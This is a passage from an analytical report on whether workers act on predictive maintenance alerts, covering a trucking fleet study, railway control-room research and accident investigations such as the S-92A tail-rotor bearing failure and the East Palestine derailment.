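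Harris and Yellen suggest that the absence of an alert gave technicians a reason to leave a truck alone. For an average truck, it lowers the chance of a breakdown that week only slightly, from 1.5% to about 1.2%, but it matters more when a technician has overestimated the risk. Technicians without alerts did so by at least 10 percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks. If a fault code leads a technician to put the risk at 13% when it is really 2%, a $600 repair looks worthwhile against a $5,000 breakdown, and the absence of an alert from a fairly good system is a reason to reconsider.

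This is reliance in Meyer's sense. The system missed most breakdowns, but relying on the absence of an alert still saved money, because technicians left to their own judgment did too many repairs. The result might not hold where a breakdown can injure someone, because the $300 saving outweighs the $60 in extra breakdowns only if the $60 includes all the harm they cause.

Harris and Yellen point out that a technician who used to repair too much out of caution might do fewer repairs once the software was in place, because the lack of an alert would be "cover" if the truck then broke down. This could happen without the technician having learned anything about engines. The model assumes that a truck's readings do not affect the technician's hidden costs, such as the risk of blame. If blame did depend on whether there had been an alert, the model would wrongly attribute the drop in repairs to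 better prediction.

### Were the ignored alerts mistakes?

The technicians who did nothing after a high-severity alert may have considered it and decided against a repair, or they may have missed it. The costs considerably support the first explanation. The average repair in the second period cost about $730 in labour and parts. If a breakdown costs $5,000, a repair is worthwhile when the risk of a breakdown is above about 15%, and if it costs $10,000, above about 7%. The true risk for a flagged truck was between 12% and 20%, close enough to the break-even point that a missing part or a full workshop could determine whether it was repaired.

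Harris and Yellen estimate that the break-even risk in the second period averaged 11.5%. Its standard deviation was about 10 percentage points because repair costs varied between trucks and weeks. If those costs follow the bell-like curve in their model, a repair was worthwhile for about half of the trucks with a 12% risk and about four-fifths of those with a 20% risk. Technicians repaired 37%. The calculation is rough, and for an average truck it predicts repairs in 15% of truck-weeks, compared with the actual 10.5%. Still, it suggests that technicians didn't act on some alerts when a repair was worthwhile.

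In the simulation, technicians made the wrong decision in 1.5% of truck-weeks with alerts, compared with 4.3% without them. They could still have been wrong in many of the cases where a high-severity alert led to no repair, because those cases make up only about 1.6% of truck-weeks.

The cost of the mistakes is better evidence. Trucks averaged slightly less than one unrepaired high-severity alert a year. Even if all of the remaining $43 came from these alerts, the average loss would be about $50 per alert, less than a tenth of the price of a repair. So if the model is right about risks and costs, some technicians probably overlooked alerts, but mostly where repairing and waiting were about equally good.

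The number of high-severity alerts is unlikely to be the reason, since a technician with 45 trucks would have received about one a week. But those trucks also produced some 450 fault codes a day, and after years of mostly false codes, technicians could have learned to skim anything on the screen. The company could find out by recording when a technician opens each alert and what the technician decides. These records would distinguish alerts that nobody opened from those that a technician read and postponed because the part was out of stock.

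### How far to trust the result

The largest weakness is that the savings appear only in the simulation. The fleet's actual repair and breakdown rates did not improve, and there was no comparison group of similar trucks without alerts. The estimated savings therefore depend on the model correctly separating the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

The technicians had also been in the job at least a year longer, and may have become better at reading fault codes for reasons unrelated to the software. The jump in repairs when an alert appeared is good evidence that the software changed what they did, but it does not show that the software caused all of the improvement in their predictions.

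The model also assumes that technicians know nothing about a truck's risk beyond what is in the data. As Harris and Yellen argue, this is more plausible for a truck with dozens of recorded sensors than for a doctor's patient. But a technician can listen to an engine, and a driver can mention that it struggled on a hill. In the model, a repair prompted by the driver's remark would be attributed to random variation in cost rather than to the technician's judgment. If technicians listened to drivers less once they had alerts, the estimated improvement is too large.

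Part of the rise from 0.598 to 0.704 could also come from having more data in the second period. The first period contains about 475 repairs, roughly a quarter as many as the second, so the estimates of the technicians' earlier beliefs are less precise. Random error in those estimates would make the technicians look worse at predicting breakdowns in the first period than they were.

The dollar figures also depend on an assumed cost per breakdown. The researchers could infer only the ratio of repair cost to breakdown cost from repair decisions, so they took a breakdown cost of $5,000 to $10,000 from conversations with the company. Much of that comes from late deliveries, annoyed retailers and drivers who might quit. For a fleet whose breakdowns cost $2,500, the same calculation would give a saving of $120 per truck.

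An earlier version of the study, in Harris's thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization* (2023), reached a similar result with a different method, using a neural network to estimate the technicians' beliefs. The software closed 79% of the gap between actual and ideal costs, compared with 85% in the later version, and again the whole gain came from spending less on repairs. Both versions use the same fleet, so their agreement is a check on the statistics but doesn't show that the finding holds elsewhere. Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025, alongside a project in progress on which workers benefit from AI. That project could add to the trucking study, which does not separate novices from veterans.

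Studying a second fleet would be more useful than applying another method, since results from other professions are less encouraging. Harris and Yellen cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, and two studies of judges that found no better outcomes after courts introduced risk-assessment software. Truck maintenance may suit predictive alerts unusually well, because technicians see the same truck week after week and eventually learn whether it broke down.

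### Other systems in use

Few organisations publish how often their workers act on maintenance alerts, and vendors usually report time saved instead. PYMNTS reports in *AI Targets Trucking's $15 Billion Breakdown Problem* that connected systems from Volvo and Mack cut diagnosis time by 70% and repair time by 25%. These gains are useful, but they cover only the work done after someone has decided to act.

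Some companies filter the alerts before a technician sees them. In Transport Topics' *AI Moves From Buzzword to Practical Tool*, an engineering director at Diesel Laptops, which sells truck diagnostic tools, describes a system that sends unusual readings to certified experts first. The technician still makes the final decision, and the model learns from that decision. As far as the data show, the alert model in the fleet that Harris and Yellen studied did not learn from technicians. They found no sign that it changed during the second period.

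The US military has responded much less to maintenance forecasts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services had started trials of predictive maintenance on some weapon systems but did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts. The Department of Defense had issued its first policy on predictive maintenance 20 years earlier.

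Mechanics may fail to act on alerts for reasons other than inattention. The services told GAO about shortages of people, parts and technology, and had only begun to let units order parts before the old ones broke. Officials also described a cultural problem that would need sustained attention from leaders. A mechanic who fully believes a forecast still can't act on it without the part, so any count of ignored alerts needs a separate category for workers who wanted to act but could not.

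The services also knew little about what the forecasts achieved. GAO made eight recommendations on measuring and monitoring the results, and six were still open in January 2026. The Navy has made the most progress, with measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. Time between failures alone would have missed the benefit in the trucking fleet, which came from doing fewer repairs. Neither measure shows how often a crew acted on a forecast.

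## What observers and interviews found in control rooms and maintenance teams

Repair records show whether a worker acted on an alert, but rarely why. A worker who did not act may have been busy with another job, recognised the alert as a side effect of planned work, or lacked the authority to order a repair. Researchers have looked for these reasons by sitting in control rooms and interviewing people who use, run or supply maintenance systems.

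None of these studies tested a digital twin. The railway studies concern conventional alarms and condition monitoring, and the interviews cover predictive maintenance in general. The findings on how workers judge whether a warning is genuine should also apply to twins, but the handling times will not, because the railway operators dealt with most alarms in under two minutes, whereas a maintenance alert can wait for days.

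### Twenty-two alarms in a railway control room

Operators in a railway electrical control room keep the tracks supplied with power and switch it off where crews need to work. For *Alarm handling for health monitoring* (2016), Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues watched six of these operators, half the staff of one London control room, for 18 hours across day and night shifts.

A researcher filmed each alarm from the siren until the operator cleared it. Clearing an alarm meant that the operator had a plan for dealing with the fault, even if he had not yet fixed it. For every 15-second interval, the researcher noted whether the operator was on the phone, talking to a colleague or using a particular part of the screen. The operator then explained what he had done and picked the mental shortcuts he had used from a list of twelve.

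Only 22 alarms came in that time. The operators expected 11 of them because they knew crews were testing or maintaining equipment that would set them off.

| | Expected alarms | Unexpected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average handling time | 23 s | 78 s |
| Intervals spent using the telephone | 59% | 13% |
| Intervals spent using the main display | 22% | 52% |

The 23-second average comes from the times of the individual alarms. Dadashi and colleagues report 41.6 seconds, but they seem to have divided the total by six instead of 11.

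When an alarm was expected, the operator usually only had to confirm by phone what the crew was doing, but he searched the display for a cause when it was unexpected. The differences in phone and display use were statistically significant. The pattern is plausible, but the test overstates its certainty because it treated 88 intervals from only 22 alarms as independent evidence.

Half of the alarms, 11 in all, therefore gave the operators little new information. Some of these may still have been useful, since an expected alarm can confirm that work is going to plan. Operators rated six of the 11 unexpected alarms as giving too much information, such as the same fact on several screens, and five as giving too little to diagnose the fault. The ratings had no category for the right amount, so they can't show how many alarms were well designed.

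Alarms with too much information took about twice as long to handle as those with too little. Operators could apparently find a missing fact faster than they could sort through duplicates. *Human factors of future rail intelligent infrastructure* (Dadashi, 2012) also identifies too much or too little information as the main source of difficulty in this kind of work. These findings are a reason to have a digital twin combine related residuals into one alert. Separate alerts about the bearing's vibration and the seal's temperature would not have helped the coal plant's engineer.

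Handling time depends on more than how hard an alarm is to understand. In one of the longest cases, the operator had too little information and had to explore three possible routes to the affected circuit breaker. The software then required him to close the breakers one at a time, which added to the delay.

### The shortcuts operators used

Dadashi and colleagues divided the handling of an alarm into four stages and matched the operators' shortcuts to them.

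| Stage | What the operator does | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Notices the alarm and its type | Filtering out some information, sorting the rest into rough categories, queuing alarms when several arrive |
| Acceptance | Decides whether it is genuine | Sorting into categories, matching it to similar past alarms |
| Analysis | Looks for the cause | Matching to past cases, stretching the evidence to fit one |
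| Clearance | Chooses what to do | Matching, stretching the evidence, trial and error |

Most of these are sensible ways to save time, and operators can check them. One operator suspected that a supply had briefly dropped below its threshold. He looked up the reading at another location, found it was also low, took this as confirmation, and corrected the problem.

Operators who match an alarm to past cases go wrong when a new fault looks like a familiar one, and planned work makes this more likely. An operator who expects alarms from a crew's testing usually accepts them without checking another source. The operators recalled unexpected alarms that staff had at first attributed to engineering work in the same area. The mistake would have led to major problems if nobody had noticed it promptly.

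Suppose a crew's work sets off 20 alarms in a night and a real fault sets off one more. An operator who blames the work every time is right about 95% of the alarms but misses the real fault. His experience that night gives him very little reason to change his approach.

Analysts who read maintenance alerts face the same problem. An analyst who knows what the operators are doing can correctly dismiss alerts caused by their work, but may also dismiss a real fault that starts while somebody is changing the load. One safeguard would be to note in advance which readings the planned work should affect and for how long. An alert about any other reading, or one that continued after the work ended, would then be easier to notice.

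### How many alarms are too many

Twenty-two alarms in 18 hours is one every 49 minutes, which is very few by the usual standards of industry. Two common references are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of engineering equipment users, and IEC 62682, an international standard for alarms in the process industries. Under both, an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or about 150 a day, is very likely to be acceptable. Two every ten minutes is about their limit for what is manageable.

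An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them, usually identified as more than ten in ten minutes. A plant could have 100 alarms in ten minutes and still meet the target for the daily average if it had none for the rest of the day. IEC 62682 therefore sets a separate target, that floods should take up less than about 1% of the time.

The times from the London control room help explain these limits. At 78 seconds each, two unexpected alarms would take about a quarter of a ten-minute period, and ten would take 13 minutes. One failure often causes many alarms in a flood, so an operator may be able to handle several together, but only after working out that they share a cause.

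The operators received few alarms, but they said their main challenge was to concentrate on them while fully occupied with other work. That work included programming power cuts for maintenance crews, phoning those crews and keeping signallers informed. At peak times they felt pressure to restore the service quickly without compromising safety. Night shifts could be so quiet that Dadashi and colleagues suspected problems with vigilance instead. The number of alarms per hour doesn't measure either problem, so a plant that meets the targets may still have operators who can't give an alarm proper attention.

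Adding slow maintenance alerts to the same list makes this worse, mainly because they stay there so long. The imaginary system that monitors 1,000 pumps gives 58 alerts a week, or about eight a day, which is only about 5% of the acceptable daily load. But if each alert stayed on the list for three weeks until a technician could inspect the pump, about 174 would be there at any time.

The London operators' alarm banner holds up to seven alarms. When there are more, an arrow at the edge shows the colour of the most urgent hidden alarm. A few unacknowledged maintenance alerts could therefore push a new alarm off the banner. An operator could make room by accepting the alerts, but this removes them from the banner even if nobody has told the maintenance team. An alert would then look settled to the operator while the bearing it warned about continued to wear.

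Maintenance alerts can also arrive when operators are already busy with alarms. A sudden change in load shifts the readings on many pumps at once, and a twin that doesn't receive the change as an input may issue an alert for each pump. If the same event sets off a flood of alarms, these alerts would add to it. Alarm floods have contributed to serious accidents, so the extra alerts could be a safety risk as well as an annoyance.

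IEC 62682 reserves "alarm" for something that needs a timely response from the operator, so an alert about a pump bearing that will last three more weeks does not belong on the operator's alarm list. It could go to an analyst's queue instead, with a message to the operator only if the pump needs to run differently today, such as at a lighter load.

### Deciding whether a railway fault is real

Railways also have control rooms for maintenance, where technicians monitor signals, tracks and other equipment and send out repair teams. For *Modelling decision-making within rail maintenance control rooms*, Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2020) interviewed six technicians from three of these rooms. The technicians had worked in the railways for 22 years on average.

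The researchers visited the rooms, but they relied on technicians' accounts of past faults instead of watching them handle the faults. They asked each technician to recall recent, challenging faults and explain what information had mattered at each stage. The 24 faults they collected therefore represent difficult cases rather than typical ones. The faults technicians chose most often included false alarms, failed signals and failed points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another).

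In 19 of the 24 cases, the technicians went through the same four stages as the electrical operators. In the other five, they were unsure whether the fault was genuine and ran an extra test. Two of those five were false alarms, and the technicians investigated what had caused them. This work helps whoever maintains the monitoring system, but it would not appear in a record of repairs.

The technicians also used information that no sensor had recorded. In one case, a signaller in the same room remarked that the system could no longer detect the position of a set of points. The technician could not control the points manually either, which convinced him that the fault was real. He then checked the voltage and current and considered the day's weather, so he had some idea of what was wrong when he sent out a team. In their notes, the researchers wondered whether the team ever heard about his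 hunch.

The model of the truck technicians' decisions left out this kind of information. A plant that moves its analysts to a remote centre might lose it, unless operators have an easy way to pass on such remarks.

In the two local rooms, technicians used their knowledge of the place and the equipment's history to judge whether a fault was genuine. The third room, a national centre, had more advanced monitoring. Its technicians trusted the system more and had less need to filter alarms or fill gaps in the evidence. Dadashi and colleagues suggest that this was because staff maintained the equipment more regularly and had recently updated the alarm thresholds.

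If so, upkeep matters to trust as much as the original design. But there were only two technicians per room, and the rooms differed in size and purpose. The study also did not measure how often the alarms were right, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

One technician said that 90% of the alarms on the fault management systems were false. He said one type of fault at a particular location came up constantly and was always false. Yet when the researchers asked how he had reached his conclusion, he talked about finding a way to send a team to check the equipment. A survey would have recorded that he distrusted the alarm, even though a log might have shown him acting on it.

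Both can be reasonable, since even an alarm that is probably false can be worth checking. But on a railway a check can be expensive, because the operator may have to slow or stop trains, and the company can be fined for the delay. The technician's figure was an estimate from memory, and false alarms that waste an afternoon are probably easier to remember than alarms that led to a routine repair.

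### Why systems fall out of use after a trial

Workers cannot respond well to a system that their employer has stopped supporting. For *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors*, Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples (2017) interviewed 13 experts about what happens when organisations introduce predictive maintenance. Most came from railways, manufacturing, nuclear power, road transport and vibration or gearbox monitoring. One came from financial services, which has long used software to predict whether customers will repay loans.

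The interviewees saw no clear line between developing a system and using it. A new system may have to run alongside the old maintenance routine for years while staff learn what normal readings look like. During that time staff have more work than before, because they must learn the new system, interpret its data by hand and keep the old routine going. Yet many organisations treat installation as the end of the project and withdraw the people and money.

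A trial can be cancelled too early because an organisation may set its maintenance budget every 12 months, while the system may need five years to show its value. Suppose a trial covers ten machines, each with a 10% chance of developing a fault in a given year, and the system catches 80% of faults. The chance that it catches nothing is 43% in the first year and about 2% over five years, so a manager who cancels it after a year without a catch may be cancelling a good system.

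When equipment deteriorates over months or years, nobody needs to look at the screen every day, and people can gradually stop looking at all. Those who check it once a week have to remind themselves each time how the system works. Interviewees therefore thought such systems needed to be especially easy to use.

Knowledge can disappear in the same way. A working system depends on people who understand the machine, the sensors, the data connection and the analysis. Some of them work for suppliers, and much of what they know is undocumented. Interviewees described several organisations that lost this knowledge when staff moved on, no longer understood how to use or support the system, and eventually rejected it. Analysts may also have nobody left to ask why an alert threshold was set at a particular level.

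Some suppliers make this worse by selling a "black box", a system that gives results without showing how it reached them. Buyers may like the simplicity, but if two such systems disagree, staff can't tell whether the results are comparable, and a threshold that worked for a water company may be wrong for a railway. Interviewees expected that users who didn't know where a system's data came from would distrust it and eventually reject it. The interviewees had similar doubts about displays with only red, amber and green lights, which can hide uncertainty and make people overconfident.

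The interviewees recommended starting with a decision that somebody has to make and then finding the data for it, because staff are more likely to forgive gaps in a system that helps them do their jobs. The purpose of that decision also needs to be clear. One interviewee observed that the project aimed to save money, whereas operators cared about improving performance. Truck technicians who thought their software was meant to prevent breakdowns rather than needless repairs could reasonably have concluded that it was failing.

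Even people who accept a prediction may struggle to act on it. Few organisations had connected their predictions to the systems that track spare parts and staff availability, so people still did most of the planning. As in the American military, an alert may go unanswered because nobody has ordered the part.

These interviews help explain how projects fail, but they are weaker evidence of which cause is most common. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, and most of the 13 interviewees had designed, supplied or introduced such systems. People in those jobs see the budgets and contracts, but they may blame a customer's small budget more readily than their own product's false alarms. The technicians who stopped opening the software might have given different reasons.

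### Who gets to refuse the advice

Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have studied refusal from the side of the people who receive the advice. In *Behavioral Maintenance Management*, van Oudenhoven describes a review of the research and interviews with experts, which the team published in 2023. It identifies four conditions that make people more likely to accept predictive maintenance:

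- trust between the person deciding and the model or its makers
- control over the decision
- enough time and attention to think about it
- a sensible choice of who in the organisation decides

Only the first condition depends mainly on the model and the people behind it. A planner could trust an alert and still leave it unanswered because 30 other jobs need scheduling that morning. A technician could agree with the alert but have no authority to stop the machine. Making the model more accurate would help neither of them. The researchers checked their ideas with only six experts, so the list can help decide what to investigate, but it doesn't measure how much each condition matters.

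The team also interviewed staff at two companies about when and why they accept or reject advice. Only planners plan maintenance at the private company, but technicians can also plan it at the public one, so the reasons for rejecting advice may differ between the two. For example, a technician may reject advice because the machine sounds healthy, and a planner because the only free crew is at another site. A company that recorded both as "advice rejected" could not tell whether to fix the alerts or the staffing.

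Predictive maintenance can change technicians' jobs as well as their decisions. A follow-up study in 2025 examined employees' views of their job demands, such as workload, and the resources that help them cope, such as support from colleagues. A technician who used to follow a fixed inspection schedule may now have to interpret a probability and defend a decision to wait. That could make the job more interesting or more stressful, depending partly on whether the technician has time to think and someone to consult.

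Asking employees can reveal such effects, but it can't show whether the system gives good advice. PrimaVera, the research programme behind the Eindhoven work, acknowledges that its method for analysing maintenance jobs captures people's subjective experience and can't be used to judge the quality of the technology or the maintenance procedures. Technicians might find alerts a burden because a threshold is badly set, or because a good system has too few people to respond to it.

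Van Oudenhoven's doctoral project, which led to the thesis *Human-Centric Predictive Maintenance* (2025), was designed to go beyond opinions by running experiments. These would vary how much control people have over the decision and how the system words its advice. They would measure both acceptance and decision quality, which can move in opposite directions. People who can overrule an algorithm may accept it more readily and then overrule it when it is right. The first experiments were to be online, with later ones in companies if possible.

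Workers in other fields also refuse advice, as maintenance staff do. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Improving the use of decision support systems* describes how logistics planners often distrust planning software and follow their own judgment instead of its advice.

False alerts give workers a good reason to refuse to act on alerts, and better job design cannot remove that reason. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that aircraft repair firms were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Like the pump crew, these firms can respond to a doubtful alert by quickly inspecting the part the next time the aircraft is on the ground, instead of replacing it.

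### Comparing what people say with what they do

Observation and interviews can lead to opposite conclusions about the same job. Operators in the London control room explained that they had a lot of other work, so they had less time for each alarm than a count of alarms alone would suggest. The film showed which screens they used and for how long, details they might not have remembered accurately.

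Neither method could show directly what the operators were thinking. Operators picked the shortcuts they had used from a list the researchers had explained beforehand, and may have settled for the one that sounded closest. The camera may also have made them more careful. Senior managers helped choose the control room because they considered it typical, but the researchers had no second room to compare it with.

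Interviews are least reliable for judging whether a feature improves decisions. The experts Golightly and colleagues interviewed thought that users needed to see how a system reached its results. Seeing this may well make people more likely to keep using the system, but in laboratory studies, explanations often pleased people without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

Small samples also limit what can be concluded when no interviewee mentions a problem. If a quarter of all railway technicians ignored alerts for fear of being blamed for train delays, there would be an 18% chance that none of the six interviewees did so, even if they had been chosen at random. Those who did might not admit it to a researcher whose work their employer helped fund, and Network Rail helped fund both railway studies.

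A company could get better evidence by combining its records with short interviews. It could pick 50 recent alerts that led to no repair, ask the people involved about each one within a few days, and have a technician inspect the machines. If workers could be honest without fear, the interviews would give their reasons, and the inspections would show how often their judgment was right.

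## What accident investigations found

When a monitored part fails in service, investigators can often trace its warning from the sensor to the person who should have acted on it, using the stored readings, the software, the written procedure and the accounts of whoever was on duty. They also know the fault was real, which nobody on duty could have known for certain.

None of the systems in these accidents was a full digital twin. They mostly compared a reading with a limit. The system in the first case came closest to a twin, because it compared each helicopter's readings with its own earlier ones. A twin might avoid some of the sensor and threshold problems described below, but once its alert reached a screen or a procedure, it would face the same problems as these systems did.

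### A failing bearing in a helicopter's tail

On 28 December 2016 a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter, registration G-WNSR, was about four feet above an unmanned platform in the North Sea when it began to spin. The pilots put it down hard, and it turned through 187° before it stopped near the edge of the deck. The two pilots and nine passengers were unhurt. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded in its *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) that if control had failed earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have come down in the sea.

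The cause was a failed bearing in the tail rotor, which keeps the helicopter pointing where the pilot wants. The bearing connects a non-rotating hydraulic actuator to the rotating shaft that sets the angle of the blades. As the bearing broke up, it twisted the actuator until part of it snapped, and the pedals no longer controlled the tail rotor. The AAIB could not establish why the bearing broke up.

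The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) had recorded the damage the day before. HUMS collects vibration data from the engines, gearboxes and shafts. One of its tools measured high-frequency vibration in the tail gearbox and compared it with the same helicopter's normal level:

ratio = vibration energy now / this helicopter's usual vibration energy

A healthy gearbox scores about 1, and the alert threshold was 1.75. On 27 December the helicopter ran for 10.4 hours, and the first reading above the threshold came 6.9 hours in. More followed in the last hour of the day, and the highest was just over 17, nearly ten times the threshold. The bearing failed the next morning, four flying hours after the first high reading, or five hours counting time on deck with the rotors turning.

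### What the engineer saw on the screen

That evening in Aberdeen, the engineer responsible for the helicopter copied its data to a ground computer. The main software, which flags high readings automatically, showed nothing abnormal. But the bearing tool was a separate program the manufacturer had added later, and it didn't flag readings automatically, so the engineer had to open a chart and look for high ones himself.

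The chart had automatically rescaled to fit all the data since the gearbox's last maintenance, 82 days earlier. The two largest readings fell within the last hour, which took up about 0.05% of the chart's width, or half a pixel on a chart 1,000 pixels wide. The vertical axis had also stretched to reach 17, so the red threshold line, normally near the top, was only about a tenth of the way up.

The engineer noticed that the line was in the wrong place but did not notice the readings that had moved it. He had never seen a reading above the threshold before. He asked a colleague, and they both thought the chart probably showed a reading above the threshold, so they tried to zoom in.

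In the main software, users could zoom in by dragging the mouse to the right, either upwards or downwards, but in the bearing tool only dragging down and to the right worked. Dragging in any other direction zoomed out, which did nothing if the whole chart was already showing. The user guide gave the direction that worked in both programs but did not mention the difference, and engineers did not always follow the guide. The two engineers' first explanation for the odd scale was correct, but after several attempts they could not confirm it in the software, so they dropped it and decided that the scale could be a software glitch.

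The first engineer was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor before signing the helicopter off. Earlier in the shift he had gone home for an hour to meet the police after an attempted break-in at his garage, and the police thought he seemed upset. He spent the rest of the evening doing scheduled maintenance and checking safety-critical work. By the time he completed the paperwork and released the helicopter at about 11:45 p.m., he had forgotten the chart. No work was left for the night shift, so there was no handover conversation to remind him.

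He had noticed evidence against the software's all-clear and meant to follow it up, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. The AAIB points out that a sticky note or a phone reminder might have been enough to remind him.

Under the company's procedure, engineers were to report any alert to its HUMS specialists in Norway, who were available at any hour. But these engineers had not confirmed that there was an alert. An instruction to report any chart they couldn't explain would have covered this case, and the specialists would probably have recognised the problem quickly. The data went to Norway automatically overnight, for review the next day. The specialists found the high readings and phoned Aberdeen at 1:11 p.m., more than four hours after the accident.

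### What the pilots could not see

On the first leg the next morning, HUMS recorded 12 sets of data from the tail gearbox, and the last nine were above the threshold. The pilots had no way of knowing this, because the only HUMS warning that could appear in the cockpit during flight was that the memory card was nearly full.

The helicopter swung 45° to the right as it lifted off from its first platform, although the commander had pressed the left pedal fully. He landed, tried again and found that the controls responded normally. The pilots attributed the swing to wind, a reasonable guess on a deck with tall structures nearby and a crosswind from the left. They chose a familiar explanation, as the railway operators did when they blamed unexpected alarms on engineering work. They then took off for the second platform, five minutes away.

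More frequent downloads would have helped only to a limited extent. The company allowed at most five flying hours between downloads, far stricter than the British limit of 25, but this bearing failed only four flying hours after its first high reading. Assume that every bearing fails after the same four hours and that the first high reading is equally likely at any point between two downloads. If an engineer reads every download immediately and correctly, downloading every five hours catches 4/5, or 80%, of these failures in time, and downloading every 25 hours catches 4/25, or 16%.

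The threshold was not the problem either. Sikorsky tried other thresholds on the recorded data, and none gave more than four flying hours' warning. New indicators for this bearing extended the warning to just over 16 hours, but engineers developed them knowing which part had failed, so the indicators may give less warning of the next failure.

Sikorsky had already released software in May 2015 that would have fixed the display by listing every reading above a threshold on its first page. The helicopter's operator was trying it out but had not switched, because the matching maintenance manual did not appear until March 2017. For users of the new software, Sikorsky had raised this bearing's threshold from 1.75 to 2.5 to eliminate false alerts, but a reading of 17 would have exceeded either threshold.

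### Two recommendations, both closed

The AAIB recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) research ways of collecting vibration data more often. The S-92A's system reads its sensors in turn, and each ten-second sample from the tail takes about a minute and a half to process, so the system monitors the tail gearbox for only about 2% of the time in cruise. It recorded nothing from the gearbox during the 45° swing. The AAIB also recommended that EASA require analysis in near real time, with any high reading available to the crew at least before take-off and after landing.

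The AAIB's status page, *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (updated January 2026), lists both as closed. EASA supported the research in 2020 but decided against it in 2025. It argued that modern systems already complete a cycle within minutes, and that the main obstacle is their need for steady flight to collect valid data. The AAIB rated that answer "Adequate".

It rated the answer to the second recommendation "Not Adequate". EASA's new guidance, issued in December 2024, allows manufacturers to offer cockpit warnings but does not require them, and EASA plans no further action. Its main argument is that a false alarm could cause an accident by making a pilot land immediately, and EASA considers it very difficult to show that a monitoring system is reliable enough to justify that risk.

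The AAIB replied that it had limited the recommendation to time on the ground for this reason. A false alarm over the sea could lead to a ditching, while one on deck means a delay and some stranded passengers. EASA's working group, which included all the manufacturers of large helicopters, still thought a requirement was unjustified and possibly counterproductive. The AAIB's argument is stronger for this accident, in which the pilots would have had at least two chances to stop before taking off. Whether the rule would be worthwhile across all helicopters depends on how many healthy ones it would ground, and neither agency gives a figure in the exchange.

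### Three detectors before East Palestine

In the second accident, the analyst missed an alert, but the rules would have required him only to monitor it. On the evening of 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated on a 149-car Norfolk Southern freight train crossing Ohio. The railway has trackside detectors that measure how much hotter each passing bearing is than the surrounding air. A healthy bearing is typically 20 to 25°F hotter, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024).

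The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release* gives the readings from the last three detectors.

| Detector | Time | Above air temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 7:37 p.m. | 38°F | No alert |
| Salem | 8:13 p.m. | 103°F | Low-priority alert to an analyst |
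| East Palestine | 8:52 p.m. | 253°F | Alarm in the locomotive cab |

The last alarm was an instruction for the crew to stop and inspect the car. The engineer was already braking for an expected red signal, but by then the bearing had worn the end of the axle into a cone. The axle failed and 38 cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Three tank cars leaked flammable or combustible liquids, which fed a large fire. Three days later, contractors deliberately blew open five more tank cars and burned the vinyl chloride inside.

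The Salem alert went to Norfolk Southern's help desk in Atlanta, not to the train. One analyst was covering every detector on the network for the desk. PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks* reports that he was working from home and told investigators he had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks. He was dealing with higher-priority alerts and did not notice this one.

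A second analyst might have noticed the alert, but the NTSB concluded that noticing it would not have prevented the derailment. The railway's rules for a single low-priority alert were to watch the train's readings at later detectors and see whether the temperature kept rising, and the analyst said he would have done that. The next detector was at East Palestine, about 19 miles further on, where the alarm came too late.

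### Why a burning bearing gave a low reading

A surveillance camera at Salem photographed fire near the bearing at about the time the detector measured 103°F. The detector measures the outside of the bearing's casing, and heat from inside can take 30 to 60 minutes to reach that surface. The 8:13 p.m. reading therefore partly reflected the bearing's internal temperature sometime between about 7:15 and 7:45.

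Waiting for another reading is usually a low-risk way to avoid acting on a false alarm, as with the pumps, but only if the fault develops more slowly than the readings arrive. Here the train took 39 minutes to reach the next detector, and the NTSB notes that a bearing below the alarm temperature can seize in less than a minute.

A digital twin might have rated the Salem reading as more serious. The bearing at the other end of the same axle read 20°F above air temperature at both Sebring and East Palestine. If a twin had predicted about 20°F at Salem too, the residual would have been about 83°F. At Sebring it would have been 18°F, and whether that stood out would have depended on how much healthy bearings vary. A twin could also estimate the temperature inside the bearing by modeling how heat moves through the casing. But with only three readings in 75 minutes, that estimate would have been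 rough, and an alert based on it would still have needed a rule requiring someone to stop the train.

Such a rule would have prompted a call to the crew soon after Salem, more than half an hour before the derailment. An analyst who saw the camera image might have called them even without a rule. The drawback would be stopping trains for healthy bearings, and how often that happened would depend on how many healthy bearings ever read 100°F above the surrounding air.

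The two federal agencies emphasize slightly different factors. The NTSB's announcement, *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*, cites the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the railway's procedures and the distance between detectors. According to Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment*, the Federal Railroad Administration points to the procedures and to inadequate staffing for relaying detector information.

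PBS reports that Norfolk Southern has since put two analysts on duty and was aiming for three. That is sensible, since one tired person can miss an alert that requires action, but extra analysts would not have stopped this train under the old rules.

### When operators have too many alarms

The analyst missed one alert among more urgent ones, but refinery operators can face far more alarms at once. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, described an alarm flood before the fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. The flood overwhelmed and distracted the control-room operators, who then responded late or wrongly to critical alarms.

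These were process alarms, not maintenance alerts, but the case is another reason to keep slow alerts off the operator's alarm list.

### A bearing that nobody was monitoring

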